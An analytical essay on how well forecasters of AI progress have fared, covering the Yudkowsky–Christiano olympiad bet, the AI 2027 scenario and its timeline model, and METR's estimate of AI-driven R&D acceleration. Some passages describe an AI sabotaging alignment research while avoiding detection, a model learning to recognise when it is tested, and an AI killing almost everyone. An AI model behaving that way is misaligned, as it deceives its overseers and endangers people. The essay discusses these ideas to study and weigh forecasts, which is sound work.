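Yudkowsky has rarely put a probability on a question that other people were forecasting too. The best example of his doing so is from November 2021, when he and Paul Christiano were arguing about how AI would develop and looked for something to bet on. They chose whether, by 2025, AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave this 8%, as he records in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later took as exactly 16%.

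AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached the standard in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that the answer was yes. The table compares the two men with others who answered nearly the same question in 2022. The last column gives the Brier score for this one forecast.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |
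| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| A commenter on Christiano's post | 30% | 0.49 |
| A prediction market, after one trader had bet it down from 58% | 40% | 0.36 |

Yudkowsky beat Christiano and both groups in the tournament, but he too thought the event unlikely. The commenter who put the chance at 30% scored better than Yudkowsky but could give no reason beyond intuition.

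Christiano had worked out in advance how much the result should change a reader's trust in each of them. Yudkowsky's forecast had given gold twice the probability that Christiano's had, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. When a commenter objected that doubling was far too much, Christiano largely agreed, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully and Christiano had never worked in the field.

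The wording could easily have changed the result. Yudkowsky and Christiano had started from an existing challenge that required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest. Neither company did, but Yudkowsky had said that his figure ignored this condition. He had also spoken of "the end of 2025", whereas Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's olympiad, so they would have disagreed about who had won if an AI had first reached the standard in November. Christiano later called this difference the largest point of confusion, in a comment preserved on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

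Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and this didn't happen. In 2025 the winning systems solved five problems and failed the sixth. A Google DeepMind system had solved the sixth problem in 2024, when only five contestants managed it, but the third problem counted as the hardest that year under Christiano's rule. He therefore underestimated AI's chances of winning the medal, and was right about the hardest problem only because of how he had defined it.

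### How the sceptics have done

Some sceptics have made equally confident predictions that failed. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no machine trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly by the following year. LeCun's broader claim that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence is still unresolved.

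In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus complained in particular that neural networks were unreliable and reasoned poorly. Anyone who took the title to mean that AI was about to stop improving would have been badly surprised by olympiad gold three years later, and more so by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But Marcus set no date by which anyone could say he was wrong.

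He did better when he made a specific forecast. In 2025 he predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of the year. He had drawn up the tasks for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and they range from following a new film to making a Nobel-worthy discovery. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the researcher Jessica Taylor judged him correct and estimated that perhaps one task had been solved. She scored twelve forecasts about 2025 by various people, and his was the only one she found wholly right.

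Most of the others had expected too much of AI. Taylor warns that this is partly a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect striking progress. Marcus also had the easier side, as forecasters often do when they predict little change within a few months.

Two of the missed forecasts came at least partly true about a year late. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis about eleven months after that deadline. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor marked false. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's own code contributions that September. Both men were wrong about the dates they gave,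 but a reader who concluded from these misses that such things were decades away would have made a bigger mistake.

Marcus predicted for 2026 that household humanoid robots would be "all demo and very little product". That forecast has a few weeks left to run, and people could reasonably disagree about what counts as "very little". On *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a prediction market about his forecasts for 2029, traders have given an 87% chance that specialised models will still beat general chatbots in many fields, but only a 32% chance that home humanoids more than five feet tall will still be demos. The market's creator decided to judge the outcomes by general consensus because he found Marcus's scoring of his own 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable".

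A much larger sample comes from davegoldblatt, who extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus published since May 2022 and had Claude and ChatGPT check them against the evidence up to March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong, and did best on specific technical criticisms. This method is better than choosing a few famous quotations. But such criticisms describe current models, and someone can describe AI's faults accurately for years without knowing how soon developers will fix them.

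Some of Marcus's claims are hard to score, as headlines on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page show. In February 2025 he wrote that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI", which was true at the time but wasn't a prediction. In April 2026 he gave nine reasons why AI isn't going to take your job "(yet)", a claim that later job losses, however large, would not disprove.

### From predicting AI to predicting catastrophe

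People also misremember what they predicted. Yudkowsky has said that he argued in his debate with Hanson that humans design cars without having a part of the brain for car design, and that general systems such as GPT-3 later proved him right. 1a3orn searched the text of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. He did find Yudkowsky making related claims, so Yudkowsky may be remembering something he did say, but in a sharper form. Forecasters who write down probabilities beforehand are less likely to make this mistake. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, gives AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each of five others, and a progress check followed in August.

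Even a well-kept record of this kind is about what AI can do, and very few forecasts of AI catastrophe have reached their deadlines. Brundage wrote in 2025 that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, would probably arrive that year. Taylor scored this as likely false because she saw no strong sign of it, although a dangerous ability can exist before anyone uses it. Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk more of his reputation, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days", as Christiano put it.

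Someone's record of forecasting AI's abilities matters to their estimate of the risk only as far as the estimate depends on those abilities. Christiano said beforehand that an AI winning olympiad gold would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a very fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Sceptics who feel safe because they think language models are a dead end should revise their views similarly when the models do what those sceptics had ruled out. Marcus has less reason to revise his, because his main doubt is whether a superintelligence could kill everyone, and he could be right about that even if he were wrong about every benchmark.

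## How has the AI 2027 forecast held up?

Yudkowsky and Marcus made most of their predictions in essays and arguments, so anyone scoring those predictions first has to decide what they meant. The AI Futures Project's predictions are easier to score because it published numerical forecasts and the code for a timeline model along with its scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It has since graded its own predictions and announced where it has changed its mind.

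Many readers trusted AI 2027 because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. That essay imagined AI's development year by year. The AI 2027 project credits it with anticipating AI that reasons step by step, American controls on chip exports, and $100 million training runs. The essay gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Its best-known successes also concern AI's abilities and the AI industry, not catastrophe.

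### The scenario and its authors' real dates

Eli Lifland described the plot in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast at OpenBrain, a fictional company, by early 2026. In early 2027, the company has nearly automated coding, and China steals its best model. Employees then find signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and one of them leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

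In AI 2027, if the company developing the AI races ahead, the AI builds successors that share its goals, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the company slows down, it switches to a safer design, and its AI's goals turn out to match people's. The authors thought the race was more likely. They also tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving alignment within a few months, but couldn't make one seem realistic.

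Lifland never thought events would follow the story exactly. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario's AI develops. The title year, 2027, was Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. He had moved to 2028 by the time they published, but rewriting the story around a later year would have taken a lot of work. The authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years. A year can be among the most likely even if the median is much later, because the remaining probability is spread over decades.

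In *Timelines Forecast*, which sets out the basis for the dates in AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that matches the company's best engineer at any coding task, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch answered the same question.

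| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that extends AI's time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | not given |
| Model that adds up remaining gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than in any of the forecasters' overall judgements. Those judgements were up to five years apart, and Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to after 2050. FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz explained the disagreement separately (Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*), but readers who learned of the scenario through a video or a headline could easily miss it.

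### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler model starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. In early 2025 the best AI succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed this length would take 4.5 months to double at first. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would have to manage tasks that take a person a month and a half of working time, while Lifland guessed ten years.

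The forecasters gave a 45–50% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, a 40–45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. In the simulation, progress also sped up as AI began to help with research.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecast's own write-up. titotal claimed no expertise in AI but plenty of experience with models, and objected most to the curve with shrinking doubling times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total for infinitely many doublings is

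4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in late 2028, about 45 months after it starts, no matter what AI could do at the beginning. The formula's time horizon for 2030 is a negative number with an imaginary part.

A formula that eventually breaks down can still be useful before then, and the authors only used this one up to the superhuman coder milestone. But because it approaches infinity, other inputs hardly affect the answer. The table shows how long each route takes before any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

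| Starting time horizon and target | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months of work | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet on the shrinking curve it takes only eight months longer to reach. The last row is deliberately absurd. A Reddit user put 15 nanoseconds into the real simulation and still got mid-2026 as the most likely date, although the median moved to 2035. The median moved because about half the simulated futures didn't use this curve, so the objection severely undermines the curve but is less damaging to the whole model.

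Lifland later replied that anyone who assumes a much weaker starting AI should also lower the probability of the shrinking curve, because the argument for it applies mainly to long tasks. The argument is that an AI able to do a one-month project needs few new skills to do a two-month one, whereas going from a one-day project to a two-day one may require more. titotal doubted this even for people, and pointed out that the argument doesn't support a figure of 10% over any other. Another curve with the same number of adjustable parameters fitted METR's data equally well but predicted a time horizon of a few months in 2030, when the forecast's type of curve predicted an infinite one. By finding plausible excuses to ignore some data points, titotal could draw six curves whose dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

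### The text, the code and the graph

Lifland preferred the second model. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap, such as handling very large programs. Most of these times were estimates based on little data. For example, Lifland allowed 6 months for AI to learn to work without automatic feedback, with a range from less than one month to 45 months.

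In the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores and got a date of 2026. Their simulation instead drew the date from ranges they had chosen, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then found the ranges in one of its tables and apologised, but still thought most readers would assume the forecast was based on the fitted curve.

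titotal also ran the model backwards. It assumed that AI was making progress about 10% faster in 2025, which sounds modest. But the same equation implied that progress in 2022 had been only about two-thirds of the normal rate, so that the pace had risen by 66% in three years. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution over that period was between 3% and 30%.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic announced a bug in this part of the code. They had meant the speed-up from AI to grow from a baseline of 1, but the code omitted the baseline. In their example, research halfway to a superhuman coder should have gone 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The mistake had moved the median about nine months earlier. It also explains titotal's strange result, because with the baseline included, the multiplier can't fall below 1 in any earlier year.

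The scenario's website showed a graph with a smooth curve of rising time horizons that ran through past measurements to a superhuman coder in early 2027, but the curve was not generated by the model. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, while the figure used in the model was 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest AI systems in METR's data and showed one of the newest at twice its real score. Lifland told titotal that the curve was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, but Scott Alexander shared a version as "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo pointed out that a new AI system fitted it.

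This is a serious problem even if nobody acted in bad faith. When people use a graph to test a forecast, a good fit proves nothing unless the graph shows that forecast.

### $500 and a disagreement

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He and Kokotajlo then paid titotal $500 under their scheme for rewarding error reports. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, which Lifland's own simulations also showed. They dropped one argument for the shrinking curve, about the delay between training an AI and releasing it, after titotal showed that, if anything, it supported the opposite conclusion. They also accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the model.

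They disputed that the forecast was worthless. They said no one has data on how AI will improve once it does most AI research, so a model that includes only what has been measured will omit some of the most important factors. They thought theirs was the "least bad" timeline model available and that publishing it let other people examine and criticize their reasoning. In their view, even someone sure that doubling times wouldn't shrink on their own should put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%.

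This reply is a decent defence of guessing, but it makes the model mainly evidence of the forecasters' judgement. One commenter wrote that careful people with a good record had an intuition and found functions that matched it, which isn't the same as extending a trend to find the date. Lifland mostly agreed, and said that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the results. He also said that the work had changed his and Kokotajlo's views, so the model did more than illustrate what they already believed. The authors eventually added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

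They first said the critique wouldn't shift their median much, then edited the reply to say it might. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, based on another reader's suggestions. The revision moved the time-horizon version's forecast from August 2027 to February 2029, and the gaps version's from December 2028 to March 2030. Most of the change came from accounting for how research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, the point Thorstad stresses.

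### Later, then sooner

By the end of 2025 the team had rebuilt its model and moved its dates later. It now forecast when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| When they forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
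| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were on track. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, against a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best system reached 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted.

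Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a run from the April 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the misleading graph on the website. The forecast would therefore have looked about right to someone who ran the code, but far too fast to someone who relied on the graph.

The overall 65% also depends on how the results are combined. The project's preferred methods gave between 58% and 66%, but counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July, newer data had raised the preferred figure to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would start and end some months sooner. The authors graded their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet of every item, so others can regrade them.

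In April, their forecasts moved to earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. New measurements had led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This saves about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at a constant four months each. So perhaps a third of his shift of a year and a half came from his impression of the model. Relying on that impression may have been sensible, but readers can't check it.

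By August the forecasters were looking for an alternative to time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. titotal had made much the same complaint fourteen months earlier. Their preferred replacement extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current speed-up at 2 times, thought the part above 1 doubled every five months, and expected an automated coder at 20 times. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. This target is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but much of the data comes from employees' guesses about their own productivity. The same update estimated that events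 were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

### METR looks inside Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

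A doubling in the pace of AI progress is larger than it may sound next to the scenario's explosion, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, methods improve faster by the square root of that speedup, so improving them two to three times as fast requires work that goes four to nine times as fast.

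Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find and estimates about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times. It is encouraging that the two numbers are close, but both are rough, and the first depends on an equation that nobody has tested at such speeds.

METR was quite unsure of its estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. AI has also improved fastest at well-specified tasks, so Kapoor and Narayanan can still argue that open-ended work is different.

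Attributing the speed-up to AI is harder than measuring it, because progress has sped up before for other reasons. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A new technique like this can produce a burst of progress without any feedback loop. METR thought that factors other than AI's help had probably also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

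METR's reasons for attributing most of the rest to AI are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up competitors. Some of that evidence had more than one plausible reading, and METR's team disagreed among themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

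Readers have to trust METR's judgement in a report about Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and might have wanted its progress to look fast. However, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which goes against that suspicion.

### Under 4%

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. In February they had listed AI's help with research among the things running behind it. The 1.7 is roughly what follows from METR's central benchmark estimate of 1.9 and its 80% guess:

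1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the team's model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs. Lifland's median forecast in August for an automated coder was January 2030. By November, he expected a more demanding milestone, an AI that can also replace the researchers, at least two years before that date.

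How surprising METR's result was depends on which end of its range is right. If Anthropic had sped up by only 1.3 times, the low end, the same calculation would give an AI-driven acceleration of 1.24 times. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

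The team tried several ways of turning the new figure into a date. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team also reran its old model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring the acceleration to have been only 1.2 in May made the forecast later. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one run in 25 matched the 1.7, which makes the model a weak basis for predicting the next few months. The extrapolations aren't independent of one another either, since most of them rely on internal Anthropic numbers. The team said it couldn't tell with any confidence why the model had failed.

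Others shortened their forecasts in the same weeks. Paul Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, whereas in early 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason, so his change is based partly on evidence other than METR's report. To the extent that people changed their forecasts because of that report, their changes don't further confirm it.

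Mowshowitz thinks the shift is in the right direction but fears that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a real possibility. He also finds the surprise odd, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their work was accelerating. Anyone who changed their views sharply in November had either ignored those statements or discounted them as marketing. Discounting them was reasonable, but it seems to have been a mistake this time.

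### Right for the wrong reasons

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the scenario's date will have been right, but the model published with it will still have been wrong. The shrinking curve had little support, the bug made the dates too early, and the graph didn't show the forecast. When the authors corrected the model, they moved their forecast towards 2030, but events then roughly matched the scenario rather than the corrected model. If the 2027 date proves right, the mistakes will have brought the forecast closer to the truth by luck, and there is no reason to expect future mistakes to do the same.

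Some of the success would not be luck. The authors had said for years that AI would begin to speed up AI research in the second half of the decade and that this would matter more than any product, and METR's report supports them. They believed this before they wrote the equations, which is a reason to take their judgement about AI research seriously and to disregard the month on a chart. Recht would add that a scenario built on companies' own plans can come true because the companies carry them out.

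titotal's record is mixed in a similar way. The criticisms of the curve and the code have lasted well, and the authors have since adopted several of them. But titotal was also confident that a "software-only singularity", runaway progress from better software without more hardware, would not work. METR's result doesn't refute that, but it has made the confidence harder to share. Finding the holes in someone's model doesn't show that the thing it predicts is far off.

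After the May 2025 revision, Lifland's models still gave superhuman coders a chance of about 25–40% of arriving by the end of 2027. If they do arrive by then, the odds would shift by a factor of 5 to 8 in favour of Lifland over a sceptic who gave 5%. If they don't, the odds would shift towards the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.6, because Lifland always thought they probably wouldn't arrive by then.

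No result of this kind tests the forecast that nearly everyone dies. The project's grades cover benchmarks, revenue, computing power and how people use AI, none of which depends on whether a superintelligence would want to kill anyone. Fast progress leaves less time to fix a dangerous AI, which should worry someone who already thinks control is hard but is little evidence against the view that control is easy. METR assessed the pace of progress and the risk of catastrophe separately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its estimate of the acceleration, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

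One earlier prediction in the scenario does bear on the danger. Before anyone votes on whether to slow down, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging alignment research. If a real company found strong evidence of this in 2027, it would support the racing ending in a way that no benchmark score can. Finding nothing would be harder to interpret, since the AI in the story is trying not to be caught.

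## What do a degree and peer review tell a reader about a forecast?

The person who found the worst faults in the AI 2027 timeline model claimed no expertise in AI, while the model's authors included a superforecaster. Most readers of the scenario had to decide whom to believe without being able to find those faults themselves. Many couldn't follow the mathematics, and few of the rest would have spent days running someone else's code.

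Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice in this position can reasonably prefer one expert to another. The problem is at least as old as Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. Alvin Goldman, a philosopher, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how each answers the other
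- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people qualified to judge experts think of them, including the degrees and posts they have earned
- the interests and biases that might distort each expert's opinion
- how often each expert has been right before

All five are harder to use for AI catastrophe than for medicine or astronomy.

### What a novice can see

A novice often can't check an expert's premises but can watch how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the rival answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick, polished answers, because a well-coached speaker can give them without knowing much. Comparing responses doesn't settle the dispute over AI, because both sides answer objections. Yudkowsky and Soares answered objections in an online supplement, Barnett and colleagues criticized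 their theory at length, and S.K. answered Barnett and colleagues line by line.

Counting the experts on each side works only if they think for themselves. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of the true claims in a field and 40% of the false ones. Learning that this expert accepts a claim doubles the odds that it is true, since 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. A second opinion multiplies the odds by

P(second expert agrees, if the claim is true) ÷ P(second expert agrees, if it is false)

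where both probabilities assume that the first expert already accepts the claim. An equally good expert who reached the same view independently doubles the odds again, and ten such experts together multiply them by about 1,000. But a disciple who copies the first expert would agree whether the claim was true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the disciple's agreement adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers.

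Hundreds of people signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but a reader can't count them as hundreds of independent opinions, because many had probably read the same few books and talked to one another. An engineer who came to worry about AI after years of dismissing the risk adds more evidence than someone who entered the field because of Yudkowsky's essays. Sceptics who repeat one famous scientist's dismissal also add less evidence, for the same reason.

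Goldman treats a degree as another form of agreement. When a university awards one, established authorities confirm that the student has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A degree is therefore only as reliable as the people who award it, and a novice needs some reason to trust them.

A track record can give a novice reason to trust an expert. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right clearly knows something the novice doesn't. The novice can then put some trust in the people that expert trains or recommends, without checking each of them.

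Computer science has a chain of trust like this because anyone can see that the programs run and the models improve. Forecasting AI catastrophe has no such chain, because nobody has correctly predicted one and so nobody has a proven ability to pass on. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder understands how developers train AI systems, which helps with some of the premises in MIRI's argument. It is much weaker evidence that the holder knows what a superintelligence would do or whether people could survive it.

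Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. In the AI dispute, an AI company's employees have a financial reason to play down the danger, and a charity that raises money to prevent it has a reason to play it up. These interests justify some suspicion of both, but a reader can't work out from them which way the average opinion leans. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect, because the people the novice would ask share it.

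### Practice and feedback

A degree is most informative in fields where people can learn to make good judgements. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was often right. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is coming and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those signs.

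Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet both conditions, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that sorted occupations by how well their experienced members perform. Livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters did well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Psychiatrists and court judges have far more formal education than livestock judges, which shows that long training isn't enough to make someone perform well. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers since the 1990s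 that people can develop expertise in making decisions, but only under particular conditions.

A person can also be an expert at one part of a job and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. AI researchers seem to be in a similar position. They soon learn whether a change to a model's training has improved its scores, so a researcher who has made hundreds of changes may have excellent intuitions about the next one. But no researcher has had feedback on predictions about whether a superintelligence would escape human control.

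Some feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them, and their illnesses seemed to confirm his hunches. AI safety testing could mislead people similarly. If developers train a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, it will behave well in those tests whether it has become safe or has only learned to recognise when it is being tested.

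Feeling certain doesn't make up for a lack of feedback. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, even when the information is poor. A detailed story of AI taking over step by step may therefore feel more convincing than it should, and so may a tidy comparison between AI and electricity.

The best evidence that education can fail to improve forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study of political experts, published in 2005. Kahneman and Klein report that highly educated, experienced specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein attribute this result to the task, which they call impossible. They write that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but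 that no one can say how.

A forecast of AI catastrophe has to predict how companies, governments and new machines will affect one another over many years, so it looks like the kind of task Tetlock's experts failed at. His result gives readers little reason to prefer a professor's p(doom) to a blogger's, and no reason to prefer the blogger's, since the newspaper readers weren't good at the task either. Knowledge or effort may help more over short periods. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters easily beat educated members of the public on questions that were settled within three years.

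Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but people can also forecast from a tested theory. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer in 1974 had no experience of ozone depletion, but they could rely on reactions measured in laboratories, so their training was a good reason to listen to them. AI researchers have no comparably tested theory of what goals a superintelligence would have, so their training counts for less when they predict its behaviour.

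### Outside one's own field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested this and found that they couldn't. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses Pauling to introduce people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they aren't. He defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. By this definition, Pauling was an expert on chemical bonds but a novice on cancer treatment.

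Many questions span several fields. To explain why the dinosaurs died out, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The risk of an AI catastrophe involves an even more varied mix. Machine learning bears on whether developers can control an AI, economics on how fast companies will adopt it, security studies on how it might gain power, and biology on whether it could kill everyone. Hardly anyone is an expert in all of these, so nearly everyone who gives a single figure for the whole question, professors included, is judging some matters outside their expertise.

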